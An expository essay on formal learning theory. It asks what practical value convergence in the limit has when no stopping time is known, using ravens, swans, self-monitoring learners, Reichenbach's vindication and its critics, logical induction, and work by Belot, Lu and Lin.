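# The practical worth of convergence in the limit without a known stopping time

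## What success in the limit is, and why nothing announces it

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of rules for drawing conclusions from observations that keep coming in. Its central standard of success is convergence in the limit, which a rule meets if, whatever the truth is, it eventually gives the right answer and keeps giving it forever. Before then, the rule may give wrong answers or none for any finite length of time, and nobody has to be able to tell when that period is over. Hilary Putnam, a philosopher and logician, and E. Mark Gold, who studied how a learner could acquire a language from examples, introduced the idea in the 1960s. Philosophers including Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly later developed it into a general account of scientific method. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised 2026) surveys that account.

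A doctor or a safety inspector has to act on a particular date, using whatever observations she has by then. Even if she knows that her rule will eventually stop making mistakes, she can't tell from that alone whether it will have made its last one by that date. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what is guaranteed.

### One question about ravens

An ornithologist examines ravens one after another to find out whether all ravens are black. This is the encyclopedia's first example, and it already contains most of the theory's ideas. Each possible world would give her an infinite sequence of observations, called a *data stream*. Background assumptions determine which worlds she has to consider, and here they allow any sequence of black and non-black ravens. Exactly one data stream contains only black ravens. Every other stream contains a non-black raven somewhere, perhaps at place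 3 or perhaps at place 3 million. The set-up doesn't use probabilities.

The example idealises in two ways. It assumes that the ravens never run out, and it counts "all ravens are black" as the right answer even if a white raven stays hidden from her forever, because the data stream would still be all black. The encyclopedia accepts this because the generalisation would at least be right about everything she observes. The hypothesis here is therefore about the ravens in the data stream.

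A *method* is a rule that takes the observations made so far and returns a *verdict* (here yes or no), or no verdict yet. Its output depends only on those observations, so if the same birds have been observed in two worlds so far, the method returns the same verdict in both. A method achieves *success in the limit* if, in every world that the background assumptions allow, it eventually returns the true verdict and never changes it afterwards. The *point of convergence* in a world is the time from which the verdict stays true.

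The order of the quantifiers in this definition matters. The definition requires a convergence time for each world, but it doesn't provide a single time that works for all of them. The time may differ from world to world, and there may be no latest one.

A bold method returns yes as long as every raven so far has been black, and switches to no for good at the first non-black one. Suppose the first thirty-nine ravens are black and raven 40 is white. The method returns a false yes thirty-nine times. At raven 40 it switches to no, which is true and which no later bird can make false, so its point of convergence in that world is 40. If the first white raven had been number 40,000, the point of convergence would have been 40,000. In the one world where every raven is black, the method is right from the first bird onward. It therefore succeeds in every world.

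A sceptical method returns a verdict only when the observations entail it. It returns no once a non-black raven has appeared, and nothing before that. In every world that contains a non-black raven, it settles on no, as the bold method does, but without first returning a false yes. In the all-black world, it never returns a verdict. This is the only one of infinitely many worlds in which it fails, but success in the limit requires it to succeed in all of them.

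This criticism of the sceptic is more modest than the traditional ones. It is only that, if all the ravens are black, someone who follows the sceptical method never answers her original question. The encyclopedia concedes that the next raven could be white however many black ones have been seen, and it does not accuse the sceptic of irrationality or of overlooking the uniformity of nature.

A sceptic can fairly reply that he has never been wrong. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James distinguished two separate duties, to believe truth and to shun error, and argued that a person's whole intellectual life is coloured by which one comes first. The sceptical method never errs but misses a truth in the all-black world, while the bold method allows some errors in order to miss nothing in the end. Success in the limit thus ranks gaining the truth above avoiding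 mistakes on the way to it. Somebody for whom one false yes would be a disaster has a reason to object to that ranking, and no mathematical result refutes her objection.

A rule that generalises can also fail, as the encyclopedia shows with a second example, based on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Emeralds are *grue(t)* if those examined before time t are green and the rest are blue. In the example, the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are all grue(t) for some t. A natural rule projects "all green" until a blue emerald appears and then settles on the grue hypothesis that fits, so it succeeds in every possible world. A perverse rule always projects the next grue hypothesis still open, so after n green emeralds it predicts blue ones from then on. If all emeralds are in fact green, this rule generalises at every step and never settles. The comparison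 does not assume that "grue" is an unnatural word, but it does depend on which data streams are possible. Under other background assumptions, the same standard can favour projecting a grue hypothesis from a run of green emeralds.

### Which questions finite data can settle

A hypothesis is *verifiable* if finite data prove it whenever it is true, *refutable* if finite data disprove it whenever it is false, and *decidable* if both hold. Data prove a hypothesis when it is true in every allowed world consistent with the data.

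"All ravens are black" is refutable, because if it is false, some raven will disprove it. It is not verifiable, because however many black ravens we see, the next could be white. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable. "The first hundred ravens are all black" is decidable by the hundredth raven at the latest.

However, a question can be decidable without a deadline fixed in advance. If the background assumptions instead guarantee that a non-black raven, either white or brown, will eventually appear, the ornithologist can ask which colour the first one will be. She cannot say in advance how many birds she will have to examine, but she will recognise the decisive one when it comes. So a *known stopping time* is a time by which the verdict is certain to be final, whether she can fix it beforehand, like raven 100, or only recognise it from the data.

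Background assumptions can also turn one kind of question into another. If the ornithologist knew that any non-black raven must turn up among the first thousand, "all ravens are black" would become decidable by the thousandth raven. Her certainty at that point would be only as well founded as the assumption.

A method can reliably signal that its verdict is final in every allowed world only if the hypothesis is decidable. Suppose that in every allowed world a method eventually marks its verdict "final", and that marked verdicts are always true. The data up to the mark in any one world would lead the method to the same marked verdict in every other allowed world with the same data, so the verdict must be true in all of them. Those data therefore prove or disprove the hypothesis. Since this holds for every allowed world, the hypothesis is decidable. Conversely, if a hypothesis is decidable,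 a method can wait until the data prove or disprove it and then mark its verdict final.

If a hypothesis is refutable but not verifiable, observations can settle that it is false but never that it is true. When the ornithologist sees a white raven, she knows that not all ravens are black and that she will never have to take that answer back. As long as she has seen only black ravens, the next one could still be white. Oddly, this means she can tell when the bold method reaches the truth if it starts with a false yes, but if all ravens are black, the method is right from the first bird and no observation ever confirms it.

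There are also questions for which no finite set of observations can refute either answer. Suppose the ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group may be the exceptions, and the same is true of any other finite tally. The strategy that worked for ravens therefore fails. If she adopts "nearly all white" and waits for a disproof, she can explain away every black swan as another exception and stay wrong for ever.

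A different method does succeed here. It starts with either hypothesis and switches to the other whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other's colour. If all but finitely many swans are white, the black ones eventually run out and the white share approaches 100%. After some point the share stays above 70%, so the method settles permanently on "nearly all white". The same reasoning applies with the colours exchanged. The method may switch any number of times before it settles, and it never proves either hypothesis.

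### Why no method can supply the missing signal

The bold method cannot detect its own success, and for the ravens no cleverer method can either. Suppose a method declares yes final after n black ravens, however large n is. In one allowed world every raven is black, and in another ravens 1 to n are black but raven n+1 is white. The observations up to raven n are the same in both worlds. Since the method relies only on the observations, it declares yes final in both worlds and is wrong in the second.

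The argument holds for any n and any amount of computing power. Waiting longer before declaring an answer doesn't help, because a white raven could still appear afterwards. Someone who accepts a small stated chance of a false declaration may be able to use a statistical stopping rule, but such rules need assumptions about how the data arise, and the raven problem includes none.

Rūsiņš Freivalds and Rolf Wiehagen precisely defined a learner that announces its own convergence. They studied the learning of computable functions, but the idea also applies to language learning. Here a language is a set of numbers, each standing for a sentence. A *text* for a language is an unending list that contains every member of the set at least once and nothing else. After each item, the learner guesses the code number of a grammar. The learner *identifies* the text if its guesses eventually settle on one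 correct grammar, and it identifies a class of languages if it identifies every text for every language in the class.

A learner is *self-monitoring* if, on every text it identifies, it outputs a special symbol, 0, exactly once to announce that it has converged, and never changes its guess from the next step on.

Now consider the class of all finite languages. Some learners identify it with no trouble. One of them always guesses the set of items that have appeared so far. A finite language has only finitely many members, so a last new item turns up at some stage, and from then on the guess is correct and stays put. Wikipedia's article *Language identification in the limit* describes this learner and adds that it arrives at the right language without being able to tell when. The same is true of every other learner for this class:

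**Proposition.** No self-monitoring learner identifies the class of all finite languages.

**Proof.** Suppose that F is self-monitoring and identifies every finite language. Then F identifies the text 1, 1, 1, … for the language {1}, so it outputs its single 0 after some number n of items. From n+1 items on, its guess stays the same, and that guess must be a correct grammar for {1} because F identifies the text.

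Now construct a second text that begins with n+1 ones and continues 2, 2, 2, …. This is a text for {1, 2}, which is also finite, so F has to identify it too. The first n+1 items are the same as before. F therefore outputs 0 after n items here as well, and after n+1 items it again guesses a grammar for {1}. By the definition of self-monitoring, it may output no second 0 and may not change its guess after the first. So F guesses {1} for ever on a text for {1, 2}, and does not identify it after all. ∎

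The proof needs only two languages, {1} and {1, 2}. No self-monitoring learner can identify the class containing just these two, although a learner that guesses exactly the set of numbers it has seen does so easily. If 1 stands for a black raven and 2 for a white one, this is almost the ornithologist's problem. Even a self-monitoring learner with complete access to its own workings would fail on the second text, so the missing signal can't be explained by an outside observer's inability to see into the learner.

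### Putnam, Gold and James

Putnam came to the idea from logic, where an ordinary decision procedure is a mechanical routine that halts with a correct yes or no. In a 1961 technical report, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, he asked what happens if the machine may change its answer any finite number of times and nobody need be able to tell whether it has finished. Anyone who always bets on the latest answer will then make finitely many mistakes and be right afterwards. Putnam called this "Humean induction" in the report. The 1965 version, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, replaces that label with talk of deciding by "empirical" means, but keeps the warning that even when the machine has reached the correct answer "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

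A standard example is the question of whether a given computer program will ever halt. A procedure can print "no", run the program, and print "yes" if it halts. Its last answer is always correct. The reason nothing signals that this answer is the last differs slightly from the ravens case. Whether the program halts is a mathematical fact, so there are no two possible worlds that agree on the early steps and differ later. But no algorithm can always detect that the last answer has been printed, because it would turn the procedure into a decision procedure for halting, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that none exists.

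In Gold's best-known paper on the subject, published in 1967, a teacher chooses a language from a known class and presents information about it piece by piece, and the learner guesses the language after each piece. Jonathan Shafer's lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) point out that the teacher never tells the learner whether a guess is correct, and compare this with the position of scientists, who never get definite confirmation from nature. Gold's criterion requires only that, after some finite time, the guesses are all the same and correct. It does not require the learner to know that this time has come.

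Gold also considered two stricter standards, which correspond to the two forms of a known stopping time. In finite identification, the learner must decide for itself when to stop and name the language. In fixed-time identification, it must name the language after a predetermined amount of data. According to the Wikipedia article, Gold showed that the class of finite languages can be identified in the limit but not under either stricter standard.

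James had made the same distinction seventy years earlier, for belief in general. Those he called absolutists hold that we can reach the truth and also know when we have reached it. Empiricists hold that we may reach it but "cannot infallibly know when". James sided with the empiricists, though he admitted that everyone is an absolutist by instinct. He compared the feeling of certainty to a bell striking twelve inside us, and he distrusted it because people have felt equally certain of contradictory doctrines. This argument is weaker than the one from ravens, since a long record of mistaken certainty does not show that a reliable sign of truth is impossible.

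The encyclopedia credits James with the remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. His words were "no bell in us tolls", and he was mainly defending the right to hold a religious belief without proof. James thought we can nearly always wait on scientific questions, because nothing forces us to choose, but that the religious choice is forced. If no bell is going to toll, he argued, a person who waits for it is also acting, and risks as much as the person who believes.

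## The objection that success in the limit is of no practical use

Suppose a publisher will print the ornithologist's field guide on 1 June. By then she will have examined 400 ravens, all black, and she has to decide whether the guide should state that all ravens are black. A critic can accept that the bold method returns yes and that it succeeds in the limit, but still deny that these facts give her any reason to print the sentence.

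This objection usually runs four complaints together. They have different targets, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

The *no-signal* complaint is that nothing marks the point of convergence. Even if the yes on 1 June is true and permanent, she can't learn that from her 400 birds.

The *arbitrary-beginning* complaint is about the standard itself. Success in the limit restricts only what a method does eventually, so it is compatible with any behaviour up to any finite time. If that is right, she cannot judge how good a method's verdict is after the 400th raven just from knowing that the method succeeds in the limit.

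The *no-ceiling* complaint is that no single upper limit on the wait holds in every allowed world. A known ceiling would also give the inquirer a signal, because she could count up to it and stop. But she can have a signal without a ceiling, as in the earlier case of the first non-black raven's colour.

The *deadline* complaint is that people have to act before the limit is reached. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1923 that "in the long run we are all dead". He was attacking economists whose theories described only the calm after a disturbance, but the line also fits the ornithologist's position, and critics of long-run guarantees have adopted it. This complaint can remain even when the others are fully answered. If she knew that 1,000 ravens would settle the question, she would have a ceiling and a signal, but she would still have to print her guide after 400.

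### Any beginning will do

The arbitrary-beginning complaint has a short proof.

If a method M succeeds in the limit, then so does any method M′ that returns arbitrary verdicts after each of the first million observations and M's verdicts from then on.

**Proof.** Take any allowed world, and let t be M's point of convergence there. From observation t or observation 1,000,001, whichever comes later, M′ returns the same verdicts as M, and these are true and never change. This holds in every allowed world, so M′ succeeds in the limit. ∎

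Any other finite number would work as well as a million, and turning M into M′ takes only a finite table of what to return at the start. If M is the bold method, M′ might return no after each of the first million black ravens. On 1 June the ornithologist could then consult two methods that are both certain to be right in the end, and get yes from one and no from the other. For any verdict she might print, some method that succeeds in the limit returns it on her data, so the advice to follow such a method does not rule out any verdict on that date.

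A method that has been right so far may still fail to converge. It could be right about the first million birds and then alternate between yes and no forever.

Hardly anybody would choose the doctored method over the bold one, and there may be excellent reasons for that preference. But convergence can't be one of them, because both methods converge.

### Reichenbach's wager

The argument over what convergence can justify is older than formal learning theory. David Hume argued that we cannot justify inferences from observed to unobserved cases without assuming what we want to prove. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach accepted this, but he appealed to convergence to give a practical reason for using induction anyway, which philosophers call his *vindication* of induction.

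If m of the first n ravens are black, Reichenbach's rule of induction is to estimate that the long-run proportion of black ravens lies within some small margin of m/n. Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, reconstructs the argument for this rule. If the proportion tends to a limit as more ravens are observed, then by the definition of a limit m/n eventually stays within the margin for good, and the rule's estimate is correct from then on. If the proportion has no limit, there is no long-run proportion for any method to find. The argument concludes that if any method works, induction does.

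Reichenbach called such an estimate a *posit* and compared it to a bet on the horse a gambler thinks is fastest. Shaffer points out that a gambler normally knows the odds, whereas here we bet without knowing whether there is a limit at all. The editor's introduction to Reichenbach's *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* instead compares our situation to that of a patient who will die without an operation, though the operation may fail.

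Laurence BonJour objected that Reichenbach's defense of induction gives us no reason to think any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed, since he claimed only that we have nothing to lose by using the rule. But that claim can be false when we need an answer by a certain date.

If the first million ravens are black and the rest alternate between white and black, the long-run proportion of black ravens is one half. After n birds, for n above a million, the observed proportion exceeds one half by about 500,000/n, so Reichenbach's estimate comes within one percentage point of the truth only after 50 million birds. A rule that gives one half whatever the data is right from the first bird, though it would be wrong for ever in most other worlds. So "if any method works, induction works" is true if working means converging eventually, but false if it means getting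 within one percentage point by the ten-millionth bird.

Shaffer tries to strengthen the wager with decision theory. One of his two arguments uses dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option that is never worse than its rival and sometimes better. Induction dominates the stubborn rule if success means finding the limit eventually, since the stubborn rule finds it in some worlds and misses it in others. But induction no longer dominates if success means being right by a given date, because the stubborn rule does better in the world just described.

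### Carnap's rivals and Salmon's repairs

In a passage that Shaffer quotes, Reichenbach also allows that other principles might reach the limit, but adds that from some point on they must agree with his rule. Rudolf Carnap, the leading advocate of a logical theory of probability, replied in 1945 that infinitely many other rules converge too. One family of them estimates the long-run proportion as (m + k)/(n + 2k), for any number k. Since k makes less difference as n grows, each of these rules converges to the limit whenever m/n does.

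After 400 black ravens, Reichenbach's rule gives an estimate of 1. With k = 1, which is Laplace's rule of succession, the estimate is about 0.998. With k = 1,000 it is 0.58, and with k = 1,000,000 it is barely above one half. Reichenbach was right that these rules must come to agree with his, but that doesn't help someone choose between them at raven 400. The arbitrary-beginning complaint therefore applies to estimates as well as verdicts.

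Carnap's remedy was to stop relying on the limit. *On Inductive Logic* (1945) treats inductive logic, like deductive logic, as a branch of semantics. On that view, how strongly 400 black ravens support a hypothesis is a logical question about the sentences involved, and it can be asked at any time. Reichenbach appealed to simplicity in his defence, arguing that if the rules are equivalent in the limit, we may as well use the most convenient one. But the rules give different values after 400 ravens, and convenience is a poor reason to choose 1 over 0.58.

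Wesley Salmon, Reichenbach's doctoral student, spent much of his career trying to repair the vindication. He began with the deadline complaint. In *The short run* (1955), he argued that the whole significance of the theory of probability depends on answering it, because otherwise we can't say why we should take account of probabilities in practical decisions. He credited the American philosopher Charles Peirce with seeing the difficulty first.

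In Peirce's 1878 example, a man must draw one card from one of two packs. One contains 25 red cards and one black, the other 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should clearly choose the mostly red pack, but if probability is just a frequency in a long run of draws, it's hard to say why, since he will draw only once. Peirce answered that to be logical the man must care about an unlimited community of people, whose choices together do make up a long run. Salmon instead looked for a rule of inference. He proposed estimating the long-run frequency from the sample, then predicting roughly that frequency in the next, finite batch. This gives a prediction by the deadline, but it requires two inferences that convergence doesn't justify at any particular date. The estimate may still be far from the limit, and the next batch may be far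 from both. Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) again stresses that practical choices can depend on predicting what will happen.

*On Vindicating Induction* (1963) answers Carnap's rivals by imposing two further requirements and arguing that alternative rules violate them. *Normalizing conditions* require estimates to behave like proportions, so that the estimates for "black" and "not black" add up to 1. *Linguistic invariance* requires that the estimates not depend on the vocabulary we use to describe the data. Laplace's rule violates linguistic invariance. If we sort ravens into black and non-black and observe 400, all black, the rule gives an estimate of 401/402 for black. If we sort them into black, white and brown, the natural extension of the rule adds 3 to the denominator instead of 2, so the same observations give 401/403.

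The two requirements single out Reichenbach's rule if we also assume that only the tallies matter, not the order of the birds. In a sample of 400 ravens, let f(m) be the estimate for a property that m of them have. Suppose we split a property with a + b instances into two narrower ones with a and b instances. The estimates must still add up to 1, and those for the other properties may not change, so f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Hence f(0) = 0 and f(m) = m × f(1). Since the estimates for a property and its absence must add up to 1, f(400) = 1, and therefore f(m) = m/400.

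This derivation does not rely on convergence. It determines an estimate for each individual sample, which convergence could not do. But it does so by requiring consistency, and a consistent estimate may be far from the truth. For example, after we observe a single black raven, the only estimate it permits is that, in the long run, all ravens are black.

The assumption about order is also needed to rule out arbitrary beginnings. Without it, one could go by the colour of the first raven alone until the millionth bird, and use m/n after that. This rule converges and satisfies both of Salmon's requirements. Grue raises a further difficulty. If every emerald examined so far is green, and all were examined before time t, then every one of them is also grue(t). The m/n rule then gives an estimate of 1 for both properties, but no emerald first examined after t can have both. Salmon restricted the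 predicates to which the rule applies to avoid the contradiction.

Hacking (1965), in *Salmon's Vindication*, described the position as combining Reichenbach's demand for convergence with Salmon's demand for independence of language. He found the claim that these two demands sufficed so remarkable that he wrote to record difficulties with it. Salmon later conceded that his requirements had made progress but were not sufficient, though he still thought the programme could succeed. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, maintained that it needed additional considerations, and that a crucial one was in Reichenbach's own writings. Kelly (1991) described the vindication as having almost no philosophical following, but he credited Reichenbach's theory with inspiring formal learning theory, which applied Reichenbach's standard of eventual success to many more questions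 than the estimation of frequencies.

### The same quarrel over mathematical sentences

A more recent dispute concerns *logical induction*, a scheme that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices. Imaginary traders, which are computer programs, bet against these prices, and no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This implies, among other things, that the probability of every provable sentence tends to 1 and that of every disprovable sentence tends to 0.

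One critic in an online discussion of the scheme argued that no computable function gives the time it must run before a sentence's probability is close to its limit. Suppose there were such a function. For any sentence, we could run the scheme until the probability was within a quarter of its limit, then check whether it was above one half. This would put every provable sentence on one side and every disprovable sentence on the other. But logicians have proved that no program can separate the two in this way for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it. So the function can't exist and, as with the halting problem, the limits of computation are why there is no signal that the scheme has run long enough.

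Another critic made a point closer to the arbitrary-beginning complaint. The construction adds traders one at a time from an endless list, so at any moment only finitely many have entered. If someone changed the program to stop adding traders after some absurdly large number, the guarantee against all traders would fail, but no output produced in our lifetimes would change. He compared Newton's method for solving an equation, which usually converges quickly, with trying every fraction in an arbitrary order and keeping the best so far. Both converge, but nobody would choose the second method just because it converges.

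A mathematician who had built a related forecasting scheme defended logical induction in the same discussion. The defender argued that the lack of a ceiling on convergence time is not a fault specific to logical induction, because if two models first disagree very late, no learner can tell them apart before then. Ordinary Bayesian inference is also slow when the correct hypothesis starts with a low probability. Cutting off the list after N traders still protects against the first N, and if simple traders are listed first, the ones we most care about should come early. The defender could also bound something like the number of mistakes the related scheme makes, though not the time by which it would have made them. It was not obvious that anything could satisfy the criterion for logical induction, whereas it is trivial that some search for a root converges. The defender therefore saw the theorem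 as an existence proof on which stronger results might build.

By the end, the defender agreed that the limiting property is too weak by itself. The critic agreed that the construction might lead to good practical algorithms, though he said he would have been just as hopeful about it without the theorem. He seems right about the theorem's value as a guide for users, but it may still be useful for research, where knowing that a standard is attainable at all can help a good deal.

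### The guarantee is not always cheap

One might go further than these critics and dismiss success in the limit as trivially easy to achieve. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025) examines the method that makes it look so easy. The task is to predict the next item in an unending sequence of 0s and 1s, given a list of all the sequences it might be. In *learning by enumeration*, one always predicts from the earliest sequence on the list that fits the data. Only finitely many false sequences precede the true one, and each eventually conflicts with an observation, so the predictions are all correct from some point on. This works for any ordering of the list, and putting a billion absurd hypotheses at the top would only postpone success.

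The recipe is no longer fully general if the learner has to be a computer program. Number all the programs, and call a sequence *self-describing* if it begins with some number k of 0s, followed by a 1, and program k generates the whole sequence. A simple program can learn every such sequence with one mistake. It predicts 0 until the first 1 appears, counts the 0s, and then copies its predictions from the program with that number. No computable learner by enumeration can learn them all, because it would need a list, generated by a single program, that included every self-describing sequence, and no such list exists. Given any list generated by a program, one can write a program that uses its own number to produce the right opening, then makes its next bit differ from the first listed sequence, the bit after that from the second, and so on. Its output is self-describing but is not on the list.

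Belot shows that the weakness goes beyond tricks with numbering. Some computable predictor has an error rate that tends to zero on every computable sequence, while no learner by enumeration can keep its long-run error rate below one half on all of them. But the successful predictor is not quick. If program N generates the sequence, Belot's bound on the predictor's failures in the first n predictions is 2^N + log₂n. For N = 100, the first term is more than 10^30.

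Belot's results about Bayesian learners bear on the no-signal complaint, because they show that a learner's confidence can't always stand in for a signal that it has converged. A Bayesian whose probabilities are computable can match the predictions of any computable predictor. But suppose it learns a family of sequences too rich to enumerate. Then for any band around 50 per cent, however narrow, its probability for the next item falls inside that band infinitely often on some sequence in the family. On that sequence the learner never becomes permanently confident, even though its predictions are correct from some point on.

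These theorems are about what a program can learn at all, and they don't make it learn any sooner. But they show that success in the limit can be a demanding standard, because some methods that look sensible fail to meet it.

### Where the replies have to do their work

Defenders of success in the limit who treat it as the minimum a method must deliver can accept all four complaints as limits on what the guarantee offers. Given the arbitrary-beginning argument, though, they must still explain what the minimum is for. It allows any verdict on any given date, so its value must lie in ruling out methods that would never settle on the right answer.

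A bound on mind changes directly addresses the problem that a method can begin arbitrarily and still converge. A method that alternates between yes and no for its first million verdicts converges as surely as the bold method, but it changes its mind almost a million times. Anyone who relies on such a bound still has to explain why the ornithologist should trust the verdict she has on 1 June.

To answer the no-ceiling complaint, we need a sample size that suffices in every allowed world. To answer the no-signal complaint, we need a stopping rule. Either will require assumptions that the raven problem does not contain, and neither answers the deadline complaint if the required observations come in after the guide has gone to press. For that complaint, we need a way to choose well while the verdict may still be wrong, which means deciding by weighing probabilities and consequences.

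## The reply that it is the least a method must deliver

The ornithologist can use a convergent method without waiting for the limit. On 1 June she can print the bold method's current answer, and correct it in a later edition if a white raven turns up. She asks only that convergence guarantee that the corrections she needs will come and will eventually stop. Charles Peirce defended induction in much the same way. He imagined an ancient Greek who notices the tide rising every half-day, tests the pattern, and provisionally accepts that it will go on for ever. In *Convergence to the Truth*, the philosopher Hanti Lin (2024) quotes Peirce's justification that the Greek's method, if he persists in it, "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into".

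Kevin Kelly, Clark Glymour and Oliver Schulte, who wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, build on this idea by requiring a method to succeed in the limit wherever the question allows it, and then adding further requirements. *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (Kelly and Glymour 2022) sets out to determine precisely when inquiry can meet the basic requirement. A method that fails it is worse than a slow one, because in some world that the ornithologist herself considers possible, it stays wrong, gives no answer or keeps changing its answer, however long she uses it.

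Statisticians have a similar standard called *consistency*, which an estimator meets if, with enough data, it very probably comes close to the true value. According to Lin, frequentist statisticians generally regard some version of consistency as a minimum qualification for any method. It is only a minimum because it doesn't determine how well an estimator does with twenty observations.

### What is wrong with failing in the limit

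Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, supports the requirement with the dominance principle that Shaffer used for Reichenbach's wager. For any method that fails in some world, there is another method that succeeds in every world where the first does, and in at least one more.

If a method fails on some data stream, we can change it to return the correct answer for that stream as long as the observations match it, and otherwise leave the method alone. The new method succeeds on that stream. Every other stream differs from that one after finitely many observations, and from then on the two methods agree, so the new one also succeeds wherever the old one did. If we make this change to the sceptical method, which fails only in the all-black world, we get the bold method.

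But the repair improves only eventual success. If the first white raven is number 401, the ornithologist would have printed an error on 1 June by following the bold method, but not by following the sceptical one.

Schulte also describes how a policy can fail in the limit even though each step looks sensible. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesized that some computer program matches human intelligence. Suppose that researchers who believe this try one program after another, and every one fails. Trying one more before giving up the belief doesn't make them less reliable in the long run, and if that program works, they avoid having retracted a true belief. But the same reasoning applies after every failure, so if they always follow it and no such program exists, they will never give up the false belief. The policy of always delaying therefore fails the requirement of convergence,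 but the requirement gives no way to identify which delay was too long.

### Swans, and which questions a method can settle

Keeping a hypothesis until the data refute it is a more respectable policy. It works for the ravens but can fail for the swans, which are all white or all black with finitely many exceptions. Suppose the first 1,000 swans are black and all the rest are white. If the ornithologist starts with "nearly all black" and waits for a refutation, she will still believe it after a billion white swans. The rule with the 70% threshold starts with the same verdict but switches at the 2,334th white swan, when white birds first exceed 70% of the total. After 3,000 swans both policies still return the same false verdict, and an observer could not tell from their record so far that only one of them will correct itself.

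The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem on which questions a method can settle in the limit, and refers to Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) for the proof. The theorem covers questions whose rival answers can be numbered, even if there are infinitely many. Some method settles such a question in the limit if and only if each answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or", where the list may also be infinite. "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it means that no swan is black, or at most one is, or at most two are, and so on. Each of these claims is refutable, as "at most two" would be by a third black swan.

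The condition is enough because we can put the refutable claims for all the answers into one numbered list and always return the answer to which the earliest unrefuted claim belongs. Only finitely many false claims precede the first true one. Once the data have refuted those, the returned answer is true and never changes. For the swans, we can alternate between the two answers: no black swans, no white swans, at most one black, at most one white, and so on. This gives a majority rule, with ties going to white.

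Conversely, suppose a method settles the question. Then an answer is true exactly when, for some number n, the method returns that answer at every step from n onward. For any particular n, the claim that the method does this is refutable, because a different answer at step n or later would refute it. So each answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims, one for each n, joined by "or".

The theorem partly supports Karl Popper's advice to hold on to conjectures until observations refute them. A reliable method can always follow this advice, provided its conjectures are more specific than the answers themselves.

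Some questions fail the condition. Suppose the ornithologist no longer assumes that one of the colours eventually runs out, and asks whether only finitely many swans are black. Whatever method she uses, she could meet white swans until it answers "finitely many". It must eventually give that answer, or it would fail if all the remaining swans were white. She then meets one black swan, followed by white ones until the method gives that answer again, and so on without end. The stream contains infinitely many black swans, but the method keeps returning to "finitely many". Every method can fail in this way, so the failure is not a fault of her method in particular.

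In *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, Lu (2026) proves a theorem on the corresponding question about prediction. A fixed but unknown rule labels every possible input 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of rules that includes the right one, and predicts each label before seeing it. Lu calls the class consistent (statisticians use the word differently) if some learner makes only finitely many mistakes, whichever rule in the class is right and whatever inputs arrive. The number of mistakes may depend on the rule and the inputs.

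This is possible exactly when we can order all the finite records of labelled inputs that the rules allow so that two conditions hold. The learner reduces its record to the part that comes earliest in the order. First, records that disagree about a label must never reduce to the same part, so that the part determines the learner's predictions. Second, no single rule can generate an endless sequence of records, each earlier in the order than the last. Every mistake moves the selected part strictly earlier, so the mistakes must stop.

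For example, suppose each of infinitely many numbered nests holds one raven, and only finitely many ravens are white. Records with more white ravens rank first, then shorter records rank before longer ones, and a fixed list breaks any remaining ties. The selected evidence is then the set of white ravens seen so far. The learner predicts black for every other nest, and each mistake adds a white raven to the set. Lu proves that the selected evidence always eventually stops changing, but in this example the learner cannot tell which change is the last, since any unvisited nest may hold another white raven.

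Lu warns that the result doesn't minimise revisions or identify which hypotheses are simple. For example, a learner that predicts white for each of the first million nests before looking inside may make up to a million extra mistakes and still meet the definition. Lu discloses that OpenAI's GPT models contributed substantially to the theorem and its proof. The main results also have a formal version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

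### Aiming for the strongest guarantee available

Requiring only convergence in the limit still allows a method to give arbitrary answers at first. Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) argues that inquirers should find out which guarantees are attainable for their question and insist on the strongest. Lin traces this strategy to Putnam and Gold, and elsewhere names Kelly's 1996 book and Schulte's work as later examples. On that reading, Kelly's answer to the short-run objection is to set the standard as high as each question permits. Lin's *Unified Inductive Logic* (2024) extends the principle to statistics and machine learning, where the best available guarantee may be a high chance of getting close to the truth.

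For ravens, the ideal would be *uniform convergence*, where one sample size is enough in every allowed world. No method achieves it. *Pointwise convergence*, or success in the limit, is attainable but weak. Lin places pointwise convergence combined with *stability* between the two. A method is stable if, once it returns the true verdict, it always returns that verdict afterwards. He takes the ideal of stability from Plato's *Meno*, in which true opinions are not worth much until we tie them down, because they run away.

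Requiring both convergence and stability limits what a method can return on 1 June. Suppose a method returns no after 400 black ravens. If it converges, it must eventually switch to yes if the black ravens continue, say after 1,000. But raven 1,001 may be white. In that case the correct answer was no all along, and the method switched away from it, so it is not stable. A method that is both convergent and stable therefore never returns no while every raven so far has been black. This excludes the doctored method that returns no for the first million black ravens, which convergence alone allowed.

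Lin compares the reasoning to that of a party guest who may drink or drive but not both, so if she must drive, she must not drink. Stability links what a method does now to what it does later, so a requirement on its later behavior also constrains what it does now.

This answers Carnap's complaint that convergence does not constrain the short run, but the new rule requires little. It lets the ornithologist either return yes or withhold judgement. A method that withholds judgement through the first million black ravens and then returns yes is also convergent and stable, though it would leave her with nothing to publish until then.

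### The hard raven problem

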